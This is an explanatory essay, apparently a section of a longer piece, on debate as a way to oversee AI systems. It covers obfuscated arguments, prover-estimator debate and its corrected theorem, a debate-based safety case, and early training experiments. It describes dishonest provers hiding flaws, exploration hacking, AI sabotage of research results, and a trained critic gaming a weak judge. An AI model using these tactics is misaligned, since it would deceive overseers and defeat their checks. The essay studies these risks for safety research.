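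A second sign of a hidden flaw is that the conclusion depends on every step being true. Li and colleagues recommend strong suspicion when a single wrong piece of evidence could overturn an argument and every piece depends on fuzzy human judgement. This is sensible advice for the social scientist's paper, but many sound arguments have the same structure, including most mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their procedure will reject some sound arguments. It rejects all arguments that small errors could overturn, because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

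This would lose fewer true claims if honest provers could find sturdier arguments. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But independent evidence may not exist for some of what an AI system learns from data, such as how to translate a language it has never seen translated.

The judge could also ask how the prover really came to believe the conclusion. Someone who builds an obfuscated argument invents it afterwards, so it won't match their real reasons. Barnes and Christiano reply that honest arguments often don't match either. An engineer may see at a glance that a shelf will sag, then write out load calculations that played no part in the judgement. The judge can't check the engineer's instinct, even if it is excellent.

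### Whether someone would have found the error

An honest prover can also argue that if there were a mistake, the opponent would have found it by now. This can be very strong evidence if the opponent is good at finding flaws. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 50% chance of a flaw, and the opponent searches without finding one. The chance of a flaw falls to about 1% if the opponent would have found an existing flaw 99% of the time, but only to 49.7% if the opponent would have found it 1% of the time.

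The distinction depends on the opponent's skill with this kind of argument, and Barnes and Christiano give three reasons why an honest prover may be unable to show this skill. The opponent may lack it, the prover may not know whether the opponent has it, or the prover may know only from long experience that it can't convey in a debate. A reader of their post suggested holding a separate debate on whether the argument is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's evidence might be just a feeling, after many physics problems, that one approach is clean and another is messy.

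The opponent's failure to find a flaw is even weaker evidence that the argument is sound if the prover is more capable than the opponent. Irving wrote under the 2025 post that the theory assumes both debaters have the same knowledge, for instance because they are copies of one model. A stronger prover could make arguments that the opponent cannot defend against.

Mathematicians have spent years in the judge's position. Around 1990, Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem about ∞-groupoids, which are algebraic structures that describe shapes. In 1998, Carlos Simpson released a paper with a counterexample, but he could not say which step of their proof was wrong. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Other mathematicians now had two contradictory expert arguments and no known mistake in either. According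 to the magazine Nautilus, Voevodsky went through the details for years and remained sure of the result, before confirming the error in autumn 2013.

The theorem had a skilled critic with a strong reason to find the wrong step, yet for 15 years it would have been a mistake to argue that the proof was sound because someone would have found a flaw. Nobody here was trying to deceive anyone, and we can't tell from one case how often such errors survive.

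### Questions with a secret answer

The opponent could test what the prover knows instead of arguing about it. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving propose doing this with a "trapdoor", a secret that makes a hard question easy for whoever holds it.

A prover who rules out a factor of RSA-2048 in each of nine intervals is implicitly claiming to know how to tell whether an interval contains a factor. The opponent can test that claim as follows:

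1. The opponent multiplies two large random primes. This takes a moment, and the opponent now knows which interval contains a factor of the product.
2. It asks a fresh copy of the prover, which has not seen the debate, whether that interval contains a factor.
3. If the copy answers yes or no, the opponent may make this question the new topic of the debate. If the answer is wrong, the opponent can follow the error down to a leaf, because it knows the factor.
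4. If the copy answers "I don't know", the opponent has to go back and choose a step from the original argument.

With small numbers, the opponent might multiply 3,001 by 13,001 and ask about 39,016,001, using the same nine intervals as for 40,069,027. The smaller factor is in the fifth interval, so a copy that rules out all nine is wrong about the fifth. A copy that picks an interval at random is right one time in nine, and would pass five such tests in a row about once in 59,000 attempts.

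The test works only if the opponent can make questions of this kind and the copy cannot tell them from the questions that come up in real debates. For example, if the opponent always chose two primes very close together, the copy could factor their product with a well-known shortcut and pass every test, even if it had no information about the factors of RSA-2048.

### Where the test breaks down

For some hard questions, nobody can make a matching one with a known answer. The post's example uses a cryptographic hash function h, which turns any input into a string of bits that looks random. Computing h is quick, but the only known way to get a particular output is to keep trying inputs. The question is:

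given x, find w such that h(x, w) = 0,

where x, w and the output are each n bits long. With n = 256, each attempt has a chance of about 1 in 10^77. To make a test question, the opponent needs an x together with a w that solves it, and finding even one such pair is hopeless.

A small change to the question makes the test work:

given x and y, find w such that h(x, w) = y.

The opponent now picks x and w at random, computes y, and hands over only x and y. To anyone without w, they look like two random strings, just as in a genuine question, but the opponent can choose the output to fit the solution. Many other puzzles also let the opponent start from the solution. For example, if the task is to find a large group of people in a network who all know each other, the opponent can pick the group first and then add the missing acquaintances.

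Brown-Cohen and Irving also looked for a general condition that would make trapdoors available. Suppose every kind of question comes up about as often as its opposite. The opponent could then take any candidate solution, check whether it passes the question's test, and ask for a solution that passes or one that fails, whichever it already has. However, a question and its opposite can differ enormously in difficulty. It is easy to find out whether a road network has a route of at most 50 km between two towns, but finding out whether it has a route longer than 50 km that never visits the same place twice is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The condition would therefore require debaters to answer questions that no feasible method can settle.

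A similar problem arises in everyday arguments. To test a prover that says the social scientist's code works, an opponent could plant a bug in a similar program and ask a fresh copy of the prover whether that program works. But planted bugs may be easier to spot than the ones an AI system makes without noticing.

A reader of the post raised the more basic objection that the copy could answer "I don't know". A dishonest prover could learn to be confident about its own arguments and plead ignorance about everybody else's questions. The judge can't just penalize that answer, because a prover may honestly know the factors of one number but not another. Whoever created RSA-2048 could have known its factors without being able to factor any other number of that size. The reply was that the judge would need some assurance that the questions are related in difficulty, and that nobody yet knew how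 to state this in a useful form. Brown-Cohen and Irving moved on to the procedure they described in 2025.

### Giving one side an advantage

The same discussion suggests a simpler method: run the debate twice, giving one side more computation the first time and the other side more the second time. If the verdict flips, it depended on which side had more computation, and the judge should trust neither result.

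This test works for questions such as "which is the best hotel in town for under £100?" A prover who searched for an hour may suspect that a better one exists, and an opponent with ten hours will probably find it. But with RSA-2048, an opponent can do a thousand times more work and still not find a factor, so the verdict stays the same. A judge can rely on the test only if they know that extra work would have exposed a flaw. Otherwise, someone would have to show that problems with such a wide gap between no progress and a full solution always have another structure that a judge can exploit.

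Kovařík and Carey (2019) had already suggested a related check in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, swapping the order in which the debaters speak. In the simple model they studied, called feature debate, two debaters each choose an answer and then take turns revealing one true fact about the world, up to N facts each. The judge updates correctly on every fact but ignores that the debaters may have chosen it strategically. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

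If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, the honest debater can reveal all of them without help, and the judge reaches the right answer. With even one more fact, the judge can end up completely wrong.

For example, suppose there are five statements, all true, and the question is whether the number of true statements is odd. A judge who thinks each statement is equally likely to be true or false stays at 50% until the debaters reveal the last one, because that one always decides the answer. If neither debater has enough turns to reveal all five, the best strategy for both is to answer "50%", even though the correct answer is yes.

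Now suppose the judge thinks each statement has only a 1% chance of being true. As the debaters reveal the statements one by one, the judge's confidence that the number is odd goes from 5% to 96%, then to 3%, 98%, 1% and finally 100%. The judge is very sure at every stage and changes sides every time. If each debater has only two turns, the last debater to speak can leave the judge at least 95% sure that this debater's answer is right.

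Swapping the speaking order would show that the second debate is unreliable, since the other side would then win. Kovařík and Carey conclude that a debate is probably far from tracking the truth if the order makes a big difference. But an answer can be just as unreliable when the order makes no difference, as in the first debate, where the judge ends at 50% either way.

Their model also shows how a debater can stall with true statements. Some facts raise a problem for the right answer and others fix it, but both kinds are equally unlikely, so the judge ignores them at first. When the dishonest debater reveals a problem, the judge's belief in the right answer drops sharply until the honest debater reveals the fix. In the running example, the opponent might point out that somebody edited the study's data file a week after publication, and the prover would have to show that the edit only corrected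 a column heading.

If answering an objection takes three facts, stated one per turn, the honest side needs 30 turns to answer ten objections. The debate may end with several unanswered, and a judge who checks statements at random will find only true ones. When an answer takes a single turn, swapping the speaking order reveals the trick, because the honest side can answer the last objection only if it speaks last. When an answer takes two or more turns, the dishonest side can win in either order by raising an objection near the end.

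None of this happens when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, because their effects on the judge's belief (measured as log-odds) add up and the order doesn't matter. If both sides present their strongest evidence first, the judge can also stop early. For example, if one side's latest fact was worth half a point and it has four facts left, it can gain at most two more points, so the judge can stop if that side needs three.

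### Whether errors can hide everywhere

These tests would matter less if obfuscated arguments were possible only in special subjects. A commenter on the 2024 post suggested that this may be the case, because the prover has to spread the chance of an error over many leaves. Factoring makes this easy because the intervals look much alike. In most subjects the opponent knows something about some of the branches, which narrows its search. If it can rule out six of the nine subclaims at each of four splits and chooses at random among the other three, it reaches the wrong leaf once in 81 debates instead of once in 6,561.

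Claims learned by an AI system from a great many examples seem a natural place for a thinly spread error. The same commenter saw a difficulty even there, because someone who lies about how to translate a language might soon contradict themselves.

By 2025, Barnes thought it plausible that the method for building obfuscated arguments would not work for every claim, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. Irving wrote that most experiments since the physics debates had been too weak to detect the problem, and hoped that new datasets and more debates between people would help settle the matter.

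## Asking the opponent for probabilities instead of a flaw

An opponent who has run a primality test on RSA-2048 knows that one of the prover's nine intervals contains a factor, but not which one. In an ordinary debate, this opponent has to pick an interval and will usually pick one that contains no factor. But the opponent could accurately say that each interval has about a one in nine chance of containing the factor. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and Irving presented in June 2025, the opponent only has to give probabilities like these.

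Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims. Bob, the opponent, becomes an estimator and gives the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then has to say which of Bob's probabilities is wrong, and whether it is too high or too low. If her argument contains an error that neither of them can find, she can't tell which probability to challenge.

### The rules

A debate goes as follows:

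1. Alice says whether the claim at the top is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, which may depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. A random draw that neither side controls turns Bob's probabilities into a yes or no for each subclaim. The aggregation rule turns those answers into an answer for the claim above. Alice gains if it differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
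5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim with more reward at stake.
6. When they reach a leaf, the judge decides whether it is true. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict, and in which direction.

In symbols, let p be Bob's earlier probability and let M be the answer from the draw, 1 for true and 0 for false. Let a be Alice's prediction, which is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Alice receives

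weight × a × (M − p),

and Bob receives the negative of that. Suppose Bob gave a claim 10%, Alice called this too low, and Bob's probabilities for the subclaims imply 40%. Alice then gains 0.3 on average, times the weight. The weight grows at every level, and at the leaf the judge's verdict takes the place of M.

Alice also receives a small starting reward if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer. Until the debate reaches a leaf, the rewards only test whether Bob's probabilities are consistent with each other. The judge has to settle one leaf, as in an ordinary debate.

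### One false subclaim among nine

In the factoring example, exactly one of Alice's nine subclaims ("there is no factor in this interval") is false, and neither debater knows which, so Bob gives each a probability of 8/9.

To see what Alice can win, suppose the judge could settle a subclaim directly. Alice picks the fourth interval and says that Bob's estimate is too low. Eight times out of nine the subclaim is true, and she gains 1/9. Once in nine times it is false, and she loses 8/9. On average she gets

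8/9 × 1/9 − 1/9 × 8/9 = 0.

She also earns zero on average if she says "too high" or picks a different interval. The same holds for any number of subclaims q if Bob gives each one a 1/q chance of being false.

Even when Alice picks a true subclaim and correctly says "too low", she gains only 1/q. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if she hides the flaw again at the next split, the error in Bob's estimate is at most 1/q². In the running example, Bob gives a leaf a 1 in 6,561 chance of being false after four splits. Random descent would expose the false leaf just as rarely, but the prover would win all the other debates, whereas Alice gains almost nothing from them here.

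Bob must also keep his probabilities consistent. He knows from the primality test that the number isn't prime, so he gave the top claim 0%. If he gave each subclaim an independent 8/9 chance, the draw would make all nine true about 35% of the time, and Alice could profit by saying 0% was too low.

He avoids this by letting each estimate depend on the earlier answers. He gives the first subclaim a probability of 8/9. If the draw makes it true, he gives the second 7/8, then the third 6/7, and so on. If the first eight come out true, he gives the ninth 0. As soon as one comes out false, he gives all the rest 1. Every draw then contains exactly one false subclaim, and each subclaim still has an overall 8/9 chance of being true.

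Bob never had to find the factor. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare him to someone reviewing code with all its logic in one giant function. The reviewer can be fairly sure the code has bugs without being able to name one, and whoever wrote it may not know where they are either.

### How an honest prover catches a false doubt

But these rules also let Bob attack a true claim by doubting every part of it a little, so an honest Alice needs a way to expose him.

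Suppose the top claim is true and Bob gives it only 10%, so his doubt is 90 percentage points too high. To stay consistent, he must also doubt some of the subclaims, by an amount that depends on the aggregation rule. If the top claim requires all nine subclaims to be true, he can give each a 10% chance of being false and assume that no two are false together. The nine doubts then add up to 90%. He repeats this at each split, so his doubt about any one subclaim falls to 1.1%, then 0.12%, then 0.014%. When the judge finally confirms a leaf, Bob has given it a probability of 99.986%, so he loses almost nothing for lying about the top claim.

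Suppose the claim holds if most of its nine subclaims are true, and all nine are. At least five would have to be false for the claim to be false, so Bob's 90% doubt about the claim means that his doubts about the subclaims must add up to at least 5 × 90%, an average of 50% each. Alice picks the subclaim he doubts most. Over the next three splits, he can bring his doubt as low as about 28%, 15% and 8.6%. He therefore gives the leaf, which is plainly true, less than a 92% chance of being true.

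Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split of a claim into subclaims ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in each subclaim's probability can change the claim's probability by at most ρε.

For example, suppose a claim holds if most of the 600 papers in a field support it, and 400 of them do. If Bob gives each of the 400 a chance ε of failing to support the claim, he expects 400ε failures on average. At least 100 papers must fail before the claim loses its majority. He can therefore make that happen with probability at most 400ε/100 = 4ε, so ρ is 4. For "all must be true", ρ equals q, since q separate doubts of ε can add up to qε. (Li and colleagues later showed that ρ equals a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, and that no procedure that treats the judge as a black box can need far fewer than ρ^d questions.)

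Here is what this means for a tree with four levels, if Bob starts with 90 points of false doubt:

| Rule at every split | ρ | Least doubt Bob must place on some true leaf | Honest Alice's guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of nine must be true, and all are | 1.8 | 8.6% | 0.053 |
| Most must be true, and two-thirds are | 4 | 0.35% | 0.00098 |
| All nine must be true | 9 | 0.014% | 0.000017 |

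The last column is 1/ρ^(d+1), with d = 4, and the largest reward possible at the leaf is 1.

In the example of an AI system that writes a large pull request, Brown-Cohen and colleagues think Alice would have to supply good test coverage. Bob may doubt that any single test shows the code is correct, but if the tests overlap enough, his doubts about individual tests can't justify much doubt about the whole.

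### What the 2026 correction changed

The June 2025 preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined the project later, found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. The old definition limited errors in the conditional probability of each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones, while the new definition limits errors in each subclaim's marginal, or overall, probability.

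Suppose an argument has nine subclaims, all of them true, and its conclusion needs most of them to be true. Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. If these doubts are independent, the chance that five or more subclaims are false, and the conclusion fails, is only about 0.09%. But Bob could instead say that there is a 10% chance of one shared mistake that makes all nine false. Each subclaim still has a 10% chance of being false, and now the conclusion does too. If he says that exactly five subclaims fail whenever any do, he can raise the conclusion's chance of being false to 18% while keeping each subclaim's at 10%.

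The old definition did not cover the shared mistake, because it included only errors that left every conditional probability close to the truth, whatever the earlier answers were. In the shared-mistake story, the probability of the second subclaim drops from 90% to zero once the first comes out false. This is a large error in a conditional probability, even though the overall chance is off by only 10 points.

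The old definition allowed Bob's doubts to shrink on the way up the tree if the argument was sturdy enough, and the theorem required them to shrink. Under the new definition, ρ is at least 1 for any split whose subclaims could overturn the claim, because Bob can always let the subclaims fail together. His doubts can therefore grow from one level to the next, and as they grow, the honest prover's guaranteed reward falls.

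The correction also affects how much one can conclude from independent evidence. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that stable arguments exist whenever every leaf has enough independent pieces of evidence behind it. They took majority votes over the evidence, a method John von Neumann used in 1956 to design reliable machines from unreliable parts. Their proof relied on the old definition. Under the new one, a majority vote still helps because ρ stays below 2 when all the evidence is sound, but adding more votes cannot bring ρ below 1.

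### The theorem

The theorem has one part about honest provers and one about all provers.

If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly, and her splits are ρ-stable, she has a strategy whose average reward is at least

1/ρ^(d+1),

whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. (The average is over the random draws.)

For any strategy Alice might choose, there is also a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to

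c/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here c is the share of questions that Alice answers correctly, and η is a small margin that one can choose in advance. This bound doesn't require her arguments to be stable. Bob's strategy takes on the order of

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

operations, where n is the length of the question. Each operation may consult a copy of Alice.

Together, the two parts mean that Alice gains nothing by lying if η is small enough. In the majority tree with ρ = 1.8, an honest Alice is guaranteed about 0.053. If she gives the wrong answer to a tenth of the questions, Bob can limit her to about 0.048 plus η. So η has to be below about 0.005 for Bob to ensure that she does worse by lying that often.

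The first part holds because Bob can shrink a false doubt by at most a factor of ρ when he moves it down one level, and the reward for exposing it grows by the same factor. In the majority tree, if Bob keeps lying down to the leaf, Alice gains about 0.086 there. If he admits the truth at the first split, his new probabilities contradict his old one by 0.9. The weight there is 1/1.8^4, so Alice again gains about 0.086. The starting reward covers the case where Bob's first probability was right.

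### How Bob can match what Alice knows

The second part of the theorem is harder to prove because Bob may be unable to work out which subclaims are true. But he only needs to give probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. Roughly, if she picks a group of subclaims that Bob rated at 90%, about 90% of them should be true. A weather forecaster with a similar record would be hard to bet against, even if the forecaster didn't know whether it would rain on any particular day.

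Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that such probabilities exist by describing how to build them. They start by giving all 2^q combinations of answers the same probability. Then they look for a test, based on Alice's own choices, that can tell Bob's probabilities from the truth. If they find one, they shift the probabilities slightly to reduce the difference, and look again. This is online gradient descent, a standard method of learning from successive errors, and a known theorem limits how many corrections it needs.

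Suppose Alice secretly knows that the factor is in the seventh interval. She always picks another interval and says that Bob's 8/9 is too low. Her picks always turn out to be true, which is more often than Bob predicted, so a correction raises his estimate for the interval she picked. When she switches to a different one, a correction raises that estimate too. After enough corrections, the seventh is the only interval Bob still doubts, so Alice has revealed the flaw by avoiding it.

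Nobody can carry out this construction for hard questions, because working out each correction requires the true answers. But the finished strategy is a list of corrections, which Bob can apply without knowing where they came from. The proof therefore shows that a reasonably fast Bob exists for each Alice, but it doesn't provide one, so training would have to find something similar.

The factor 2^(3q) arises because the construction tracks every combination of answers to the q subclaims. With three subclaims per split, q · 2^(3q) is 1,536. With nine, it is about 1.2 billion, so the theorem is useful only for narrow trees.

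We could arrange the 6,561 leaves of the running example in eight levels of three instead of four levels of nine. If most subclaims must be true at each split, ρ is then 1.5. If η is a tenth of the honest reward, Bob's bound is about 15 billion operations, compared with about 700 trillion for the original tree. Both figures leave out n and an unstated constant. They are also far more than this example needs, because Bob could work through all 6,561 leaves.

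The advantage appears only in much larger trees. With three subclaims per split, each added level triples the number of leaves but multiplies the main part of the bound by only 2.25. Under the same assumptions, the number of leaves exceeds the bound at about 75 levels. A trained estimator might need far less computation than the proof allows for, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### What the guarantee leaves out

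The limit on a dishonest Alice applies on average over a set of questions. If η is a tenth of the honest reward, Alice could answer up to a tenth of the questions wrongly without Bob necessarily being able to make her worse off than if she had been honest. The theorem doesn't restrict which questions those are, so the limit would offer little protection if they were the important ones.

The proof also has Alice commit to a strategy first and Bob respond, because his strategy depends on hers. Game theorists call the stable outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium. Li and colleagues consider this much weaker than showing that honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and expect it to be harder to train for. If Alice keeps changing during training, Bob has to keep adapting.

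A true claim may also have no argument stable enough to win. If an honest Alice gives a mathematical proof in which every step must hold, her guaranteed reward is no better than what she could expect from random descent. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that Alice needs only one stable argument for each true claim, and that training would reward her for finding it.

The judge's mistakes are also a problem. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner imagined judges who always find claims with a negative tone improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so she could steer the debate towards claims the judge gets wrong. Bob could predict the judge's answers instead of the truth. But a biased judge's answers may contradict each other, and Alice could then catch Bob in the contradiction.

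Irving replied that a debate is a quick substitute for having people judge the whole tree, so if people are systematically biased, judging the whole tree would give the wrong answer too. He was particularly worried about AI systems doing safety research under such supervision, because people are eager to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes, who had led the physics debates, praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she explained that the original difficulty was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Prover-estimator debate does this more precisely, but it still rejects the honest arguments that caused trouble in the physics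 debates. She didn't think it solved the examples in her original post.

Irving agreed, but Jacob Pfau, then his colleague at the UK AI Security Institute, questioned the objection. Pfau suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realised that the only unavoidable harm from them is that a procedure fails to establish some true claims. He thought those people should change their views significantly.

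The two positions are compatible. A dishonest prover can't, on average, force an honest opponent to do an impossible search if the rules let the opponent answer with probabilities. That result is much less useful to someone who wants a judge to accept the 30-step arguments about icebergs. Barnes also called the 2025 preprint's title a bit misleading and expected the team to change it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues kept "Avoiding Obfuscation" in the 2026 title, though in the abstract they write only that they "mitigate" the problem.

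Barnes also noted, correctly for the 2025 definition, that the stability condition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate. The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so it allows these arguments, but the guaranteed reward for making them can be tiny. Barnes cares about how quickly exploring the tree reveals which debater is dishonest. Making an argument sturdier or shorter can speed this up.

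We don't yet know how many real questions have stable arguments. Pfau proposed studying this with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The debaters see the textbook's proof, but the judge doesn't. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural for a textbook. It isn't obvious what would count as independent evidence of naturalness.

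### What a safety case would need from it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined what such an argument might look like for an AI system trained by debate. They had in mind prover-estimator debate, which was then unpublished.

The system in their sketch does AI research inside the company that built it, and it might sabotage that work, for example by reporting false results. It runs in a data centre with no outside connection. Researchers send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks. It returns something like a research paper, and then the researchers reset the data centre.

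The developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
- A system that plays that well gives correct answers to all but a small share of questions.
- That share will not grow during use, because debate training continues.
- A small share of wrong answers can't cause a disaster in this setting.

The debate procedure has to support the first two claims. Buhl and colleagues ask for a proof that good strategies exist for debaters with realistic computing power, with Bob needing only polynomially more than Alice. The 2026 theorem comes close to proving this when q is small and fixed. Buhl and colleagues also ask for a proof that the debate gives nearly the same answers as examining the whole tree with a human judging every leaf. An average-case guarantee is enough for them because the fourth claim allows some wrong answers.

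Other parts of the case have no evidence yet. One is the stability condition, which requires that small changes in the judgements at the leaves not change the answer at the top. Buhl and colleagues left the space for its evidence blank. They point out that if the condition failed, the system would be less useful but not less safe, because the procedure would give no answer to the questions where it failed.

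A more serious gap is exploration hacking, in which a system deliberately avoids trying some strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Suppose Bob knows a way to expose Alice's lies but never uses it. Alice's rewards would look fine, and the theorem would offer no protection, because it only shows that a good Bob exists. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding Alice fixed and training Bob further as a partial check. If her reward hardly falls, Bob was probably not holding back. They don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee.

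In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues also note that prover-estimator debate doesn't stop a debater from switching between two meanings of a term, as the dishonest side did with "the iceberg" in the physics debates. Cross-examination was the remedy there, and they hope that someone can combine it with prover-estimator debate.

They did not think that anyone could make a strong safety case of this kind in 2025. The theorem's history is another reason for caution. The proof was supposed to be among the firmest evidence in the case, but its first published version contained an error that the authors corrected 13 months later.

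### A first attempt with language models

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. The debates were about multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, whose passages are often several thousand words long. Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. Larger commercial models acted as the judge, with a majority vote over several checks of each leaf.

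Guan and Hou updated the estimator, Bob, in every round of training and the prover, Alice, only in every fifth, so that Bob could respond to Alice. Neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the model hardly changed from its starting point. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. The largest took four days to complete 120 rounds.

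In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%. Each problem makes the other worse. If a subclaim is irrelevant, the judge's verdict on it is no evidence about the answer, so neither debater gets a useful signal.

Guan and Hou conclude that current training methods can fail to teach models a game even if it rewards honesty in theory. They also argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but their evidence for this is thin. All their models were small by 2026 standards, their trees were shallow, and they included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. They also trained the estimator directly on the judge's verdicts about subclaims, instead of giving it the negative of the prover's reward. They say the results don't refute the theory. The experiment shows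 that small models struggle to play the game at all, which leaves open whether capable ones would play it honestly.

Other researchers have had more success with a simpler game. A 2026 post, *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, describes training in which one model proposes a solution to a competition maths problem, another criticises it, and a weaker model judges. The proposed solutions became more accurate. But the critic learned to attack everything in harsh language, and the weak judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In one version, the critic first agreed with the solution, then denounced it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. An estimator couldn't use this tactic, because it gives only numbers and loses reward for doubting a leaf that the judge finds true.

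## Sampling steps by how much the conclusion depends on them

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent has to give probabilities that the prover can't beat, but the theorem shows only that such probabilities exist. Li and colleagues designed a procedure in which the opponent needs no opinion about any subclaim. He uses the aggregation rule and the prover's answers to work out how much the conclusion depends on each subclaim, then draws one subclaim at random with matching probabilities.

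Suppose Alice defends the social scientist's study with nine subclaims and says they are all true. The first is that the data come from the stated source. Each of the other eight is that the result holds up under a different statistical method. Under the aggregation rule, the conclusion stands if the first subclaim and at least five of the other eight are true.

If the conclusion is false, then either the first subclaim (the data source) is false or at least four of the other eight (the methods) are. A uniformly random pick would expose a false data source only one time in nine. Bob does better by picking the first subclaim with probability 1/3 and each of the others with probability 1/12. If the data source is false, he picks it with probability 1/3. If four of the methods are false, he picks one of those with probability 4 × 1/12, which is also 1/3. No other set of probabilities guarantees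 him a higher chance of picking a false subclaim.

### The rules

The debaters agree on an aggregation rule and a limit on sensitivity before they start. One run then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether the claim at the top is true.
2. She splits it into q subclaims and says which are true and which are false. If the aggregation rule doesn't turn these answers into her answer for the claim above, she loses.
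3. Bob works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above the limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come out of the same calculation. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim.
5. When they reach a leaf, the judge checks it. Alice wins if her answer agrees with the judge's.

If Alice is honest and her splits stay under the limit, she wins every run, so the judge can repeat the debate many times and reject the claim if she loses even once.

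Bob needs only arithmetic and a source of random numbers, so the judge's computer could do his job. But if Bob knows that a subclaim is false, he may pick it instead of sampling, because an honest Alice wins however he chooses.

The third step deals with the argument about RSA-2048, in which every interval must be free of factors, so the sensitivity is nine at each split. If the limit is lower than nine, Alice loses at once and nobody has to look for a factor. An honest Alice whose number is prime would also lose with this argument, but she could instead offer a primality test, which a computer can run as a single leaf.

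### Two ways to calculate the sensitivity

A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them, and to no others, reverses the conclusion the aggregation rule gives. In the example above, the data source is a sensitive block by itself, and so is any group of four statistical methods.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. We give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, and we make the total as large as possible without letting the blocks that contain any one subclaim add up to more than 1:

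ρ = max Σ_B w_B, subject to Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1 for every subclaim i.

This is a linear program, a problem whose goal and constraints are simple sums. In the example, we can give a weight of 1 to each of three blocks (the data source, the first four methods and the last four). No subclaim is in more than one block, so ρ is at least 3.

Fractional weights can raise the total when sensitive blocks overlap. Suppose the conclusion requires most of nine subclaims to be true, and Alice says that all nine are. Every sensitive block then has at least five members, so any two blocks share a subclaim and only one can be counted at full weight. But there are 126 blocks of five, and each subclaim belongs to 70 of them, so we can give each block a weight of 1/70 without the weights on any subclaim adding up to more than 1. The total is 126/70, or 1.8.

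Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same best value. Here the dual puts weights on subclaims instead of blocks. Each subclaim i gets a weight t_i of zero or more, every sensitive block must contain a total weight of at least 1, and we make the overall total as small as possible:

ρ = min Σ_i t_i, subject to Σ_{i in B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

In the example, weights of 1 on the data source and 1/4 on each method meet every constraint. They total 1 + 8/4 = 3, so ρ is at most 3. The first program gave a lower bound of 3, so ρ is exactly 3. Bob divides each weight t_i by the total to get his probabilities, which are 1/3 for the data source and 1/12 for each method.

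The two programs also describe a game of hide-and-seek. Dividing the block weights by ρ gives Alice a random way to lie that always overturns the conclusion but makes any particular subclaim false with probability at most 1/ρ. Bob's weights guarantee that he finds a lie with probability at least 1/ρ. Neither player can do better if the other plays well. Aaronson's *Quantum Certificate Complexity* had used a game of this kind to study a verifier who receives a complete record and wants to confirm its conclusion by reading only a few entries.

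*On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2016) credits the measure to Tal and, independently, to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, and notes that it equals Aaronson's earlier measure up to a constant factor. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing blocks and the second as hitting them. None of this work was about AI. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show in their corrected paper that the same number governs how quickly an estimator can shrink a false doubt (the ρ-stability of the previous section).

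### Nine subclaims, six of them claimed true

Suppose the conclusion needs most of nine subclaims to be true, and Alice says that six are true and three are false. If the conclusion is false, at most four subclaims are true, so at least two of her six must be false.

Any two of the six form a sensitive block. There are 15 such pairs, and each subclaim is in five of them, so each pair can have a weight of 1/5, for a total of 3. In the dual, a weight of 1/2 on each of the six subclaims puts a weight of 1 on every pair, and the total is again 3. So ρ is 3, and Bob picks each of the six with probability 1/6. He never picks any of the three that Alice called false, because if she is wrong about those, the conclusion has more support than she said.

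If the conclusion is false, Bob has at least a 2/6 chance of picking a subclaim that Alice has wrongly called true. She then has to defend a false claim again at the next split. With four levels of this kind, each run catches a false conclusion with probability at least

(1/3)^4 = 1/81.

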